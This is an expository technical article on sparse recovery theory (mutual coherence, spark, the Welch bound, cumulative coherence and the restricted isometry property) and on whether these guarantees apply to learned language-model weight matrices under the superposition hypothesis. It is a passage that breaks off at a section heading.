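# Restricted isometry and mutual coherence of learned neural network weight matrices

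## The sparse recovery problem and the matrices it is applied to

Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a long vector from a small number of linear measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. Papers by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho started the field around 2006. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, report that it can in some cases cut MRI data collection time by a factor of six or more. The theory's main results are conditions on the measurement matrix. The two best known are low mutual coherence, which limits how closely any two columns align, and the restricted isometry property, which requires the matrix to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector.

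People who study the insides of neural networks have borrowed these results. Many of them think that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and compressed sensing could explain how this is possible. The theorems cover some matrices but not all, so the explanation applies only if training happens to produce matrices they cover.

The setup is the equation y = Ax. Here A is a dictionary matrix with d rows and n columns, n greater than d, so x has n entries and y has only d. The vector x is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero, and the positions of those entries are its support. Someone who knows A and y wants x back. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so if the system has one solution it has infinitely many, and linear algebra alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. Sparsity supplies a reason. (The solver does not know the support in advance. With the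 support in hand, and with independent columns there, the problem would be ordinary least squares.)

### Three columns in a plane

The smallest interesting case has d = 2 and n = 3. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours. Red, green and blue are assigned the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. A colour is a triple x = (red, green, blue) of amounts, and y is the sum of the three vectors weighted by those amounts. Equal amounts of the three vectors cancel, so adding the same number to all three amounts never changes y, and each y corresponds to a whole line of colours. For example, dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give y = (1/3, 0).

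If amounts are never negative and at most two of the three are non-zero, exactly one colour remains on each line, so y determines x. These restrictions exclude some colours, including salmon and white, which need all three amounts.

Recovering 2-sparse vectors in this example depends on the ban on negative amounts. Without it, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) are both 2-sparse and both give (1, 0), so the example works only for k = 1. In general, two k-sparse vectors give the same y exactly when A sends their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. So A gives every k-sparse vector a different y exactly when it sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero. In the colour example, A sends only the multiples of (1, 1, 1) to zero, and the non-zero ones have three non-zero entries, so 2k must be less than three.

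### Uniqueness, search and linear readout

Even when y determines x, computing x can be hard. The direct method is to search for the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that fits y. Bandeira and colleagues note that this search is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. Whether the sparse x is unique is therefore a separate question from whether a practical algorithm can find it. Requiring a single fixed linear map to recover x from y is more demanding still.

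ℓ1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit, chooses among all vectors that fit y the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. It favours sparse answers because the set of vectors with a given sum of absolute values has its corners on the coordinate axes, and when one inflates that set until it touches the solutions of y = Ax, it tends to touch them at a corner or an edge.

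Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one column at a time. At each step it picks the column most closely aligned with the residual, which starts as y. It then fits y by least squares using all the columns chosen so far, and subtracts the fit from y to get the new residual. It stops after k columns, or when the residual is zero.

Linear readout estimates each coefficient as the inner product of y with that coefficient's probe vector, without any search. The probes are fixed in advance and are the same for every input, whatever its support.

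The colour example is small enough to try all of these by hand. For dark red, ℓ1 minimisation returns the right answer. For yellow, (1, 1, 0), y is (1/2, √3/2), which is the negative of the blue vector. ℓ1 minimisation therefore wrongly returns (0, 0, −1), because its absolute values sum to 1 and yellow's sum to 2. Orthogonal matching pursuit makes the same mistake at its first step. A solver that also rules out negative amounts gets yellow right, because yellow's uniqueness depended on that constraint, which the standard algorithms do not use.

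Linear readout fails earlier, even on a single pure colour. The three colour vectors sum to zero, so any probe's responses to them also sum to zero. A probe that responds with 1 to red must respond with −1 in total to green and blue, and no choice of probes gets the worst error on a single pure colour below 1/3. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same three vectors as their own probes and find that adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes recovery exact whenever only one amount is non-zero. For yellow, the same decoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right support but halves the amounts. For (1, 0.4, 0), it returns zero for green.

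The gap between decoders persists in high dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear readout of all k-sparse vectors requires d to grow almost as fast as k², while d of order k log(n/k) is enough for ℓ1 minimisation on a suitable matrix. A claim that a sparse vector can be recovered is therefore incomplete without specifying the decoder.

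### Which matrix plays the part of A

A neural network turns its input into a series of activation vectors, each a list of d numbers. A feature is a property of the input that those numbers may reflect, such as whether a text is a question or is about dogs. The working hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. This is again y = Ax, where y is the activation vector, the columns of A are the feature directions, and x contains the feature values. The vector x is plausibly sparse because any one passage of text is about only a few things.

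Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be orthogonal. Definitions differ on whether the features must also be recoverable. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, define it by geometry alone. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. A network could meet the first definition and fail the second, so the stronger property should have its own name, recoverable superposition.

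There is some direct evidence for additivity. In an image network, Klindt and colleagues added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. The match was also well above a baseline in ten further examples, but not when the same test was run on raw pixels. This supports additivity in one model on a small sample, but it doesn't show how many features there are or how sparse they are. Shi and colleagues list exceptions from language models, including quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

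Coherence and restricted isometry matter little for the embedding matrix, although it seems to fit y = Ax most literally. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the embedding matrix holds one learned vector per token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so n is far larger than d. But each position in the input holds exactly one token, so x has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and Ax is just one column of A. Recovery therefore needs only that no two columns be identical. Even columns that point in almost the same direction can be told apart, given enough numerical precision. Some models, including GPT-2, add a second vector for the token's position, which complicates this slightly.

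Sums of many token vectors arise later, in attention. At each position in the text, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions and passes it through learned matrices. In the first layer, ignoring normalisation, the result combines one vector for each distinct token with appreciable weight, so k can be large. But A is then the embedding matrix multiplied by the attention layer's matrices, which may map the vectors into far fewer than d dimensions. Measurements of the embedding matrix alone are therefore not enough to assess this case.

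Restricted isometry and mutual coherence are more informative when someone deliberately represents a text as the sum of its word vectors. The matrix of word vectors is then A, x holds the word counts, and k is the number of distinct words. Even perfect recovery returns the words without their order. As Klindt and colleagues point out, "a blue triangle with a red square" gives the same sum as "a blue square with a red triangle".

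The unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is the inner product of the model's final vector h with that token's vector. If the token vectors are the columns of A, this operation is Aᵀh rather than Ax, and there need not be any sparse x behind h. Overlaps between columns still matter because two tokens with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score for any h, but this affects the model's ability to favour one token over another, not the recovery of a sparse x. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how model performance scales with width that treats tokens as the stored features at this point, though this is an added interpretation. Some models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, in which case the same measured overlaps bear on two different questions.

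The superposition claim mainly concerns another matrix, whose columns are the directions of the network's internal features. In a toy model the researcher chooses the features, so their directions are parameters that can be read directly. In a trained language model the researcher has only the activations and can't observe the matrix directly, because neither the features nor their number is known. Compressed sensing takes A as given, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for this setting. Their alternative is sparse coding, which learns both A and the sparse vectors by alternately solving for the vectors with A fixed and updating A with the vectors fixed.

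A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same idea with less computation. Its encoder estimates x in one step, using a linear map followed by a ReLU or a similar function, and its decoder multiplies that estimate by a matrix of learned directions. Training pushes the output to match the original activation while keeping the estimate sparse. The decoder matrix then serves as an estimate of A, but Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction alone does not show that the learned directions are the network's own. Low coherence in the decoder is therefore primarily a property of the SAE, and the network's own directions may not share it.

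### Guarantees for every sparse vector and for one

Many recovery theorems are about random matrices. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (Ayaz and Rauhut, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee that they give. A uniform guarantee states that, with high probability over the draw of A, the decoder recovers every k-sparse vector. The weaker, nonuniform kind fixes one sparse vector before A is drawn and states that the decoder will probably recover that vector. It does not imply that any single matrix works for all sparse vectors, because the matrices that fail may differ from one vector to the next. For ℓ1 minimisation, success depends only on the positions and signs of the non-zero entries, so the nonuniform kind can also be called a fixed-support guarantee. Computer scientists call the two kinds "for all" and "for each" (*A note on reductions between compressed sensing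 guarantees*, 2016).

For matrices with independent Gaussian entries, uniform and fixed-vector guarantees require similar numbers of dimensions. Ayaz and Rauhut quote a uniform guarantee that holds once d exceeds a constant times k ln(n/k), and prove that for one fixed vector, when n and k are large, about 2k ln(3n/ε) dimensions suffice for a failure probability of ε. The difference matters more once the matrix is fixed. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022) points out that a fixed-vector guarantee requires a fresh draw of the matrix for each new signal, while applications usually use one matrix for all signals. A trained network likewise applies one matrix A to many inputs.

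A network arguably doesn't need a uniform guarantee, since it only has to handle combinations of features that actually occur. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, for a fixed matrix and a random support. If the columns have low coherence and spread evenly enough over the space, a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU finds the support with high probability for up to order d/log n active features. Their guarantees for every support reach only order √d, even for the best-spread matrices. A random support is closer to what a trained network encounters, but the result assumes that each feature is active independently of the others. Real features are correlated (texts that mention a leash tend to mention a dog), and training may well arrange the columns to suit those correlations. Shi and colleagues note that features which rarely occur together can share opposite directions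 with little harm. A trained matrix could therefore do better than a random one on typical inputs and much worse on others.

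## Mutual coherence and the sparsity it guarantees

Mutual coherence gives the simplest guarantee that covers every support, because anyone who has the matrix can compute it. Rescaling the columns of A to length 1 changes none of the angles between them. After that, the mutual coherence is

μ = max over i ≠ j of |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|,

where aᵢ is column i and the brackets denote the inner product. So μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns. It is 0 when all the columns are orthogonal, which is impossible when n is greater than d, and 1 when two columns lie on the same line. The red, green and blue vectors have μ = 1/2, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2 and μ ignores the sign.

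Whether sparse solutions are unique depends on the spark of A, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The earlier condition for uniqueness, that A sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, holds exactly when 2k is less than the spark.

The rank is the size of the largest independent set of columns, while the spark is the size of the smallest dependent set. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a matrix with rank 4 and spark 3. Two parallel columns reduce the spark to 2 whatever the rank. The largest possible spark is d + 1, and Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability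 1. But they describe finding the spark of a given matrix as at least as hard as finding the sparsest solution. Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark and requires only the n(n − 1)/2 inner products between pairs of columns.

### From coherence to uniqueness

The bound is spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ, and the proof is short. Take p unit columns that are linearly dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + cₚaₚ = 0 for some weights that are not all zero. Let cᵢ be the weight with the largest absolute value. The inner product of the whole sum with aᵢ is also zero:

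cᵢ + Σ cⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = 0, with the sum over the p − 1 other columns.

Those p − 1 terms must cancel cᵢ. Each is at most μ|cᵢ| in magnitude, since no weight is larger in magnitude than cᵢ and no inner product is larger in magnitude than μ. Hence |cᵢ| ≤ (p − 1)μ|cᵢ|. Dividing by |cᵢ| gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ, so every dependent set has at least 1 + 1/μ columns.

The same argument can be made with the Gram matrix, the p × p table of inner products among p columns. Its diagonal entries are 1, and its other entries have absolute value at most μ. If (p − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix is then strictly diagonally dominant and therefore invertible, so the columns are linearly independent.

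Uniqueness follows at once, since it requires only that 2k be less than the spark. So a k-sparse solution is unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The result can also be used to check whether a known solution is the sparsest. If a solver returns a solution with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, no other solution is as sparse, regardless of how the solver found it.

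For the three colour vectors, the bound gives a spark of at least 3, and the spark is exactly 3 because the vectors sum to zero. The threshold for k is 1.5, which matches the earlier finding that only single colours are safe when negative amounts are allowed.

### Two algorithms with the same threshold

Below the same threshold, practical algorithms find the solution. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) and *Sparse representations in unions of bases* (Gribonval and Nielsen) proved this for ℓ1 minimisation. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) extended it to orthogonal matching pursuit.

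The matching pursuit argument compares how small the inner product of the signal with a correct column can be with how large it can be for a wrong one. Let y be a sum of k columns a₁, …, aₖ with coefficients x₁, …, xₖ, of which x₁ is the largest in absolute value. The inner product of y with a₁ is x₁ plus k − 1 interfering terms, each at most μ|x₁| in absolute value, so its absolute value is at least |x₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ). For a column outside the support, the inner product contains only interfering terms, and its absolute value is at most kμ|x₁|. The algorithm therefore chooses a correct column first if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. After the least-squares fit, the residual is still a combination of the same k columns, so the argument applies again. The residual is also orthogonal to every column already chosen, so the algorithm never picks one twice and finds the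 whole support after k steps.

ℓ1 minimisation recovers x if every other solution x + e has a larger sum of absolute values. Since x and x + e are both solutions, Ae = 0, and the calculation in the spark proof shows that no entry of e accounts for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of ‖e‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of e's entries. If k is below the threshold, any k entries account for less than half of ‖e‖₁. Moving from x to x + e can therefore lower the sum by less than half of ‖e‖₁ on the support of x, but raises it by more than half elsewhere, so x has the smallest sum.

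(One practical detail is easy to miss. Coherence ignores the lengths of the columns, but ℓ1 minimisation does not: it prefers long columns, which need smaller coefficients. Bruckstein and colleagues correct for this by weighting each coefficient by the length of its column.)

The two algorithms are very different, but Tropp traces their shared threshold to a condition on individual supports, which he calls the exact recovery condition. To check it, we fit each column outside the support by least squares using the columns inside, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every outside column, both algorithms recover every vector on that support. Yellow fails the test because blue is minus the sum of red and green, so the absolute values of its coefficients total 2. Low coherence is one way to ensure that every support of size k passes.

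Bruckstein and colleagues report that the two algorithms often behave differently in experiments, even though they share the same threshold. Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that either algorithm finds the solution. For a matrix made of two orthonormal bases, every k-sparse solution is unique when k is below 1/μ, but Tropp shows that the exact recovery condition can fail once k reaches about 0.91/μ. Between these two values of k, orthogonal matching pursuit can miss a unique sparse solution.

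### The Welch bound and the √d limit

Coherence can't be made as small as one likes. The Welch bound is the smallest value that n unit vectors in d dimensions could possibly have:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

The derivation uses the Gram matrix of all n columns. Its diagonal entries are ones, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are non-zero, because the columns are d-dimensional. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, which leaves at least n²/d − n for the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries. Their average square is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest square is at least the average.

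A matrix meets the bound exactly when both inequalities in this argument are equalities, which means that all non-zero eigenvalues are equal and every pair of columns has the same absolute cosine. Such a set of columns is called an equiangular tight frame, and the three colour vectors are an example. Real equiangular tight frames can exist only if n ≤ d(d + 1)/2. *On the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Sustik, Tropp and colleagues, 2007) reports that, even within that range, numerical experiments find them for very few combinations of d and n.

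Putting the Welch bound into the uniqueness threshold gives the most that coherence could ever guarantee:

k < (1 + √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)))/2.

When n is many times d, the square root is close to √d, so the limit is about √d/2 active columns. A guarantee for k active columns then requires roughly 4k² dimensions. The limit is looser when n is barely above d. At n = d + 1, the smallest possible μ is 1/d and the limit is (d + 1)/2.

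The limit on the sparsity that coherence guarantees comes partly from the matrices themselves and partly from the method. Consider the standard basis of a 4-dimensional space together with the columns of a Hadamard matrix whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2, which gives μ = 1/2. Adding the Hadamard columns (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of the first two standard basis vectors, so two different 2-sparse vectors give the same y. The pattern continues in larger spaces. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the coherence is 1/64, and some set of 64 standard basis vectors has the same sum as some set of 64 Hadamard columns. The spark is exactly 128, which equals Gribonval and Nielsen's lower bound of 2/μ for two orthonormal bases. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*, prove that the coherence bounds on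 spark for unions of orthonormal bases are tight.

So some matrices with excellent coherence do lose uniqueness at a sparsity of order √d. A Gaussian matrix of the same size has a coherence about six times worse but a far larger spark, 4,097, and one cannot tell from μ alone which kind of matrix one has. A larger spark also helps when y is noisy. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the Stable Recovery of the Sparsest Overcomplete Representations*, show that the sparsest solution can be recovered stably throughout the range k < spark/2, not only below the coherence threshold, though that solution may still be too hard to compute.

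### A matrix with 4,096 rows and 32,000 columns

These dimensions are typical of the token matrix of a mid-sized language model. The Welch bound is

√(27,904/(4,096 × 31,999)) ≈ 0.0146.

Its reciprocal is about 68.5, so the threshold is 34.8 and the guarantee covers at most k = 34. No real matrix of this size meets the bound exactly, because a theorem of Peter Neumann requires 1/μ to be an odd whole number in any real equiangular set with n greater than 2d. A matrix can come close, however. Tropp notes that for some d, including 4,096, one can combine d or more orthonormal bases and keep μ at 1/√d. Eight bases supply more than enough columns here, and their coherence of 1/64, or 0.0156, gives k = 32.

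We shouldn't expect training to find such an arrangement, so random columns are a fairer comparison. The cosine between two random unit vectors is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, here 1/64. The largest of N normal draws is near √(2 ln N) standard deviations. There are about n²/2 pairs, so N is of order n² and the largest cosine is near √(4 ln(n)/d). Since ln 32,000 is 10.37, this comes to √(41.5/4,096), or about 0.10. The formula gives a slightly high value at this size, and a closer calculation gives 0.094. Either value puts the threshold between 5 and 6, so k = 5.

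If a single pair of columns has cosine 0.9, then 1/μ is 1.11 and the threshold is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. Any pair with cosine 1/3 or above has the same effect, because k = 2 requires μ < 1/3.

| Columns (d = 4,096, n = 32,000) | μ | Largest k that μ guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound (not attained at this size) | 0.0146 | 34 |
| Taken from eight orthonormal bases | 0.0156 | 32 |
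| Random | about 0.10 | 5 |
| Random, with one pair at cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both random matrices, with and without the planted pair, have a spark of 4,097 with probability 1, so every vector with up to 2,048 non-zero entries is still the unique solution at its sparsity. The guarantee from coherence is 400 times smaller for one matrix and 2,000 times smaller for the other, and improving it takes many more dimensions. To guarantee k = 34 for 32,000 random columns, d would have to exceed 150,000, which is more than enough to give every column its own dimension.

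The last row of the table depends on one pair out of 512 million. In the random matrix, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.012, the root mean square is 0.0156, and 99.9 per cent of pairs are below about 0.051. Planting the bad pair raises the mean by about two billionths and leaves the other two figures effectively unchanged, but it reduces the guarantee from 5 to 1 because the theorem uses only the maximum. A large root mean square can rule out a guarantee, since μ is at least as large, but an average can't establish one.

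Averages are the right statistic for other questions, such as how a model's average loss changes with width. Every overlapping pair contributes a little to that loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the loss's decline with width by the typical squared overlap, which shrinks like 1/d. That explanation can be correct even for a matrix whose μ is close to 1, so it matters which statistic a report of measured cosines in a language model gives.

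### Cumulative coherence

Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most extreme overlap. He replaces it with the cumulative coherence, or Babel function, μ₁(m). Each column has a total, the sum of its absolute cosines with the m other columns that overlap with it most, and μ₁(m) is the largest of these totals. It equals μ when m = 1 and never exceeds mμ. Computing it from the Gram matrix requires little more than sorting each row.

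Summing actual overlaps, instead of assuming that each one is as bad as the worst, improves both results. Any m columns are independent if μ₁(m − 1) < 1. And ℓ1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every k-sparse vector if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

When all the overlaps equal μ, the Babel condition reduces to the coherence threshold. It improves on that threshold when large overlaps are rare. Tropp gives the example of an infinite sequence of vectors in which the cosine between the i-th and the j-th is (1/5) to the power |i − j|. Neighbours have cosine 0.2, so coherence guarantees only k = 2. But a vector's overlaps with the others shrink so fast with distance that their sum stays below 1/2 no matter how many are added, so the Babel condition holds for every k.

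The same thing happens with one bad pair of columns. Suppose the columns come from eight orthonormal bases, and one column is tilted towards another from the same basis until their cosine is 0.4. The tilted column's cosines with all the others stay at or below 0.021. The coherence is now 0.4, and the sparsity it guarantees drops from 32 to 1. But the Babel function is at most 0.4 + 0.021(m − 1), which is 0.484 at m = 5 and 0.505 at m = 6. These sum to less than 1, so both algorithms recover every 6-sparse vector.

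If the tilt is 0.9, the Babel condition also fails from k = 2, because 0.9 appears in both terms. The Babel function still gives a better uniqueness result than coherence alone: any six columns are independent, so 3-sparse solutions are unique, whereas coherence guarantees this only for k = 1. The recovery condition fails only because it counts the pair twice. One term covers overlaps within the support and the other covers overlaps between the support and an outside column, and a single pair can't be in both groups at once. When Tropp's exact recovery condition is checked separately for supports that contain both columns of the pair, one of them or neither, the strictest requirement is 2(k − 1) × 0.021 < 0.1. This holds up to k = 3, so both algorithms recover every 3-sparse vector. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) addresses the same weakness with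 a bound on the spark that also uses the second-largest overlap.

None of this overcomes the √d limit. *Restricted Isometric Compression of Sparse Datasets into Low-Dimensional Varieties* (Pop, Teodorescu and Teodorescu, 2024) states a Welch bound for the Babel function, under which μ₁(m) is at least m times the ordinary bound when m is below √(n − 1). For the 4,096 × 32,000 example, the highest sparsity that can be guaranteed is again k = 34. For random columns, the guaranteed sparsity rises slightly, from 5 to roughly 7. Guarantees for larger k need a condition on many columns jointly, such as restricted isometry.

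The results so far assume that y is exactly a sum of k columns, which is true of almost no vector. Tropp also shows that if μ₁(k) ≤ 1/3, then for any y, k steps of orthogonal matching pursuit leave an error at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best k-column approximation. The random matrix satisfies this condition up to at least k = 3, where the factor is 4.4. If one pair of columns has cosine 0.9, the condition fails even at k = 1.

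## The restricted isometry property and what it adds

Mutual coherence compares columns two at a time. The restricted isometry constant δ_k covers k columns at once. It is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every k-sparse x,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) when δ_k is below a stated threshold for a stated k. If δ_k is 0.1, multiplying by A changes the squared length of a k-sparse vector by at most 10 per cent.

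δ_k can also be defined using Gram matrices. For a support of k positions, let G be the Gram matrix of the corresponding columns. For unit vectors x on that support, ‖Ax‖² ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of G to the largest. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, therefore describe δ_k as the greatest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of G, over all supports of size k. In the colour example, each pair of vectors has inner product −1/2, so its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1/2 and 3/2, and δ_2 = 1/2. All three vectors sum to zero, so their Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Its other two eigenvalues are both 3/2, so δ_3 = 1.

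Some papers use lengths instead of squared lengths in the definition, including *Iteratively re-weighted least squares minimization for sparse recovery* (2008) and Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson's *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019). The two constants are not interchangeable. An unsquared constant of 0.5 allows squared lengths to grow by a factor of 2.25, which corresponds to a squared constant δ of 1.25. The unsquared constant must be below about 0.307 to guarantee a squared constant below 0.707.

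If δ_2k is below 1, every k-sparse solution is unique. Uniqueness requires that A map no non-zero 2k-sparse vector h to zero, which holds because ‖Ah‖² is at least (1 − δ_2k)‖h‖², a positive number.

The converse is false, although Blanchard and colleagues note that people often assert it. Uniqueness depends only on the lower inequality. Doubling every entry of A quadruples all the eigenvalues and can push δ_2k far above 1, but it doesn't change which vectors A sends to zero.

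The lower inequality also guarantees that the squared distance between the images of two k-sparse vectors is at least 1 − δ_2k times the squared distance between the vectors. Spark gives no such lower bound, so a matrix of spark 4,097 might still map two very different sparse vectors to almost the same point, and a little noise would then make them hard to tell apart.

### The null space property

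The null space of A, the set of vectors h with Ah = 0, determines whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector. The null space property of order k requires that, for every non-zero h in this set, the absolute values of any k entries sum to less than half the total for all entries.

Cahill, Chen and Wang (2015), in *The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property*, recall that the null space property is both necessary and sufficient for exact recovery without noise. The earlier proof for mutual coherence established sufficiency, since it showed that low μ implies the null space property, which in turn implies recovery. For necessity, suppose the property fails, so that some nonzero h with Ah = 0 has at least half of its sum of absolute values on a set T of k positions. Let x equal h on T and zero elsewhere, and let x′ equal zero on T and −h elsewhere.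 Then Ax = Ax′ because Ah = 0, and the sum of absolute values of x′ is no larger than that of x, so ℓ1 minimisation either returns something other than x or faces a tie.

In the colour example the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). One entry accounts for a third of the sum and two entries for two thirds, so the property holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. Taking red and green as T reproduces the earlier mistake, in which ℓ1 minimisation replaced yellow with minus blue. (If negative amounts are impossible, a weaker condition on the null space is enough.)

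### From restricted isometry to ℓ1 recovery

Restricted isometry is useful because it implies the null space property. The first step of the proof is to show that A keeps k-sparse vectors nearly orthogonal if they have no position in common. If u and v are two such vectors of unit length, then u + v and u − v both have squared length 2, so the squared lengths of A(u + v) and A(u − v) both lie between 2(1 − δ) and 2(1 + δ), where δ is short for δ_2k. The inner product of Au and Av is a quarter of the difference between those squared lengths, so its absolute value is at most δ.

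Now take any h in the null space. Let h₀ be its k largest entries in absolute value, h₁ the next k, and so on. Because Ah = 0, A(h₀ + h₁) equals minus the sum of Ah₂, Ah₃ and the rest. Taking the inner product of both sides with A(h₀ + h₁) gives

(1 − δ)‖h₀ + h₁‖² ≤ δ(‖h₀‖ + ‖h₁‖)(‖h₂‖ + ‖h₃‖ + …).

Here ‖h₀‖ + ‖h₁‖ is at most √2‖h₀ + h₁‖. No entry in a block exceeds the average size of the entries in the block before it, so ‖h₂‖ + ‖h₃‖ + … is at most 1/√k times the sum of the absolute values outside h₀. Finally, the sum of the absolute values inside h₀ is at most √k‖h₀‖. Combining these,

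(sum inside h₀) ≤ √2δ/(1 − δ) × (sum outside h₀).

The null space property holds if the factor is below 1, which means δ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. This is the threshold in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (Candès, 2008).

Later papers raised it in small steps, to 0.472 and then 0.497, until Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, proved that

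δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

is enough. They also showed that it can't be improved: for any margin above 1/√2, however small, and any k large enough, some matrix has δ_2k within that margin and ℓ1 minimisation fails on one of its k-sparse vectors. This is one member of a family of conditions, δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t) for any t of at least 4/3. Using a larger t permits a larger constant but requires control over more columns at a time. There is also a sharp condition on k columns alone, δ_k < 1/3.

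"Sharp" here refers to the worst matrix. Many matrices with δ_2k above 1/√2 still allow ℓ1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse vector.

The same threshold covers noisy measurements and vectors that are only roughly sparse. Suppose y = Ax + e, where the noise e has length at most ε, and the solver minimises the sum of absolute values among all vectors whose image lies within ε of y. Cai and Zhang's bound on the error of the answer x̂ has the form

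‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂σ/√k,

where σ is the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries of x. The constants depend only on δ_2k. At δ_2k = 0.25 they are about 4.9 and 3.8, and at 0.5 they are 11.8 and 7.6. At 0.7, just inside the threshold, C₁ is over 360, so a matrix can meet the condition and still have a noise guarantee too weak to use.

The second term matters if a network's activations contain many faint features. If 25 entries equal 1 and another 1,000 equal 0.01, the faint entries have a combined length of only 0.32, but σ is 10. With k = 25 and δ_2k = 0.25, the bound is then 7.6. The 25 strong entries have a combined length of 5, so the theorem does not rule out an estimate of zero.

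### Why random matrices satisfy the condition

The argument for random matrices has two steps, and the first concerns a single vector x fixed in advance. If A has independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that each column has expected squared length 1, then ‖Ax‖² is an average of d independent terms, so it concentrates around ‖x‖². Ayaz and Rauhut give a bound that holds for a wide class of random matrices. The probability that ‖Ax‖² differs from ‖x‖² by more than a fraction t is at most 2exp(−cdt²), for a constant c.

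To extend this from one vector to every vector on one support, choose a finite grid of unit vectors that comes close to all the others. About 9^k points are enough in k dimensions, and if A roughly preserves the length of each grid point, it does so for everything between them. To extend it to every support, add up the failure probabilities over all the supports, of which there are at most (en/k)^k. The total is at most

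2 × 9^k × (en/k)^k × exp(−c′dδ²),

for another constant c′. This is tiny once d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k)/δ². The argument uses nothing about the matrix except the concentration bound, as *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) points out.

The required d grows almost linearly with k, whereas the guarantee from coherence needs d to grow with k². However, the constants are large enough to matter at the sizes of language models. For a Gaussian matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, summing a standard tail bound on singular values over supports in this way shows that δ_2k is below 1/√2 for k = 7 with probability above 99 per cent. Multiplying the whole matrix by about 0.92, which has no effect on ℓ1 recovery, centres the eigenvalues better around 1 and raises this to k = 13. Coherence guaranteed k = 5 for the same matrix. The difference grows with k.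 For k = 34 and 32,000 random columns, this calculation needs roughly 9,200 dimensions, while coherence needs more than 150,000.

The limit on support size comes mostly from requiring the eigenvalue bounds to hold for every support. With d = 4,096, a single support of 500 columns, chosen before the matrix is drawn, satisfies the bounds used for k = 13 with probability above 99.9 per cent. Requiring the same bounds for all supports at once reduces the support size from 500 columns to 26.

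None of this applies directly to a trained matrix, because the concentration step requires x to be independent of A, and training adjusts the columns in response to the combinations of features that occur.

### What coherence implies about δ_k

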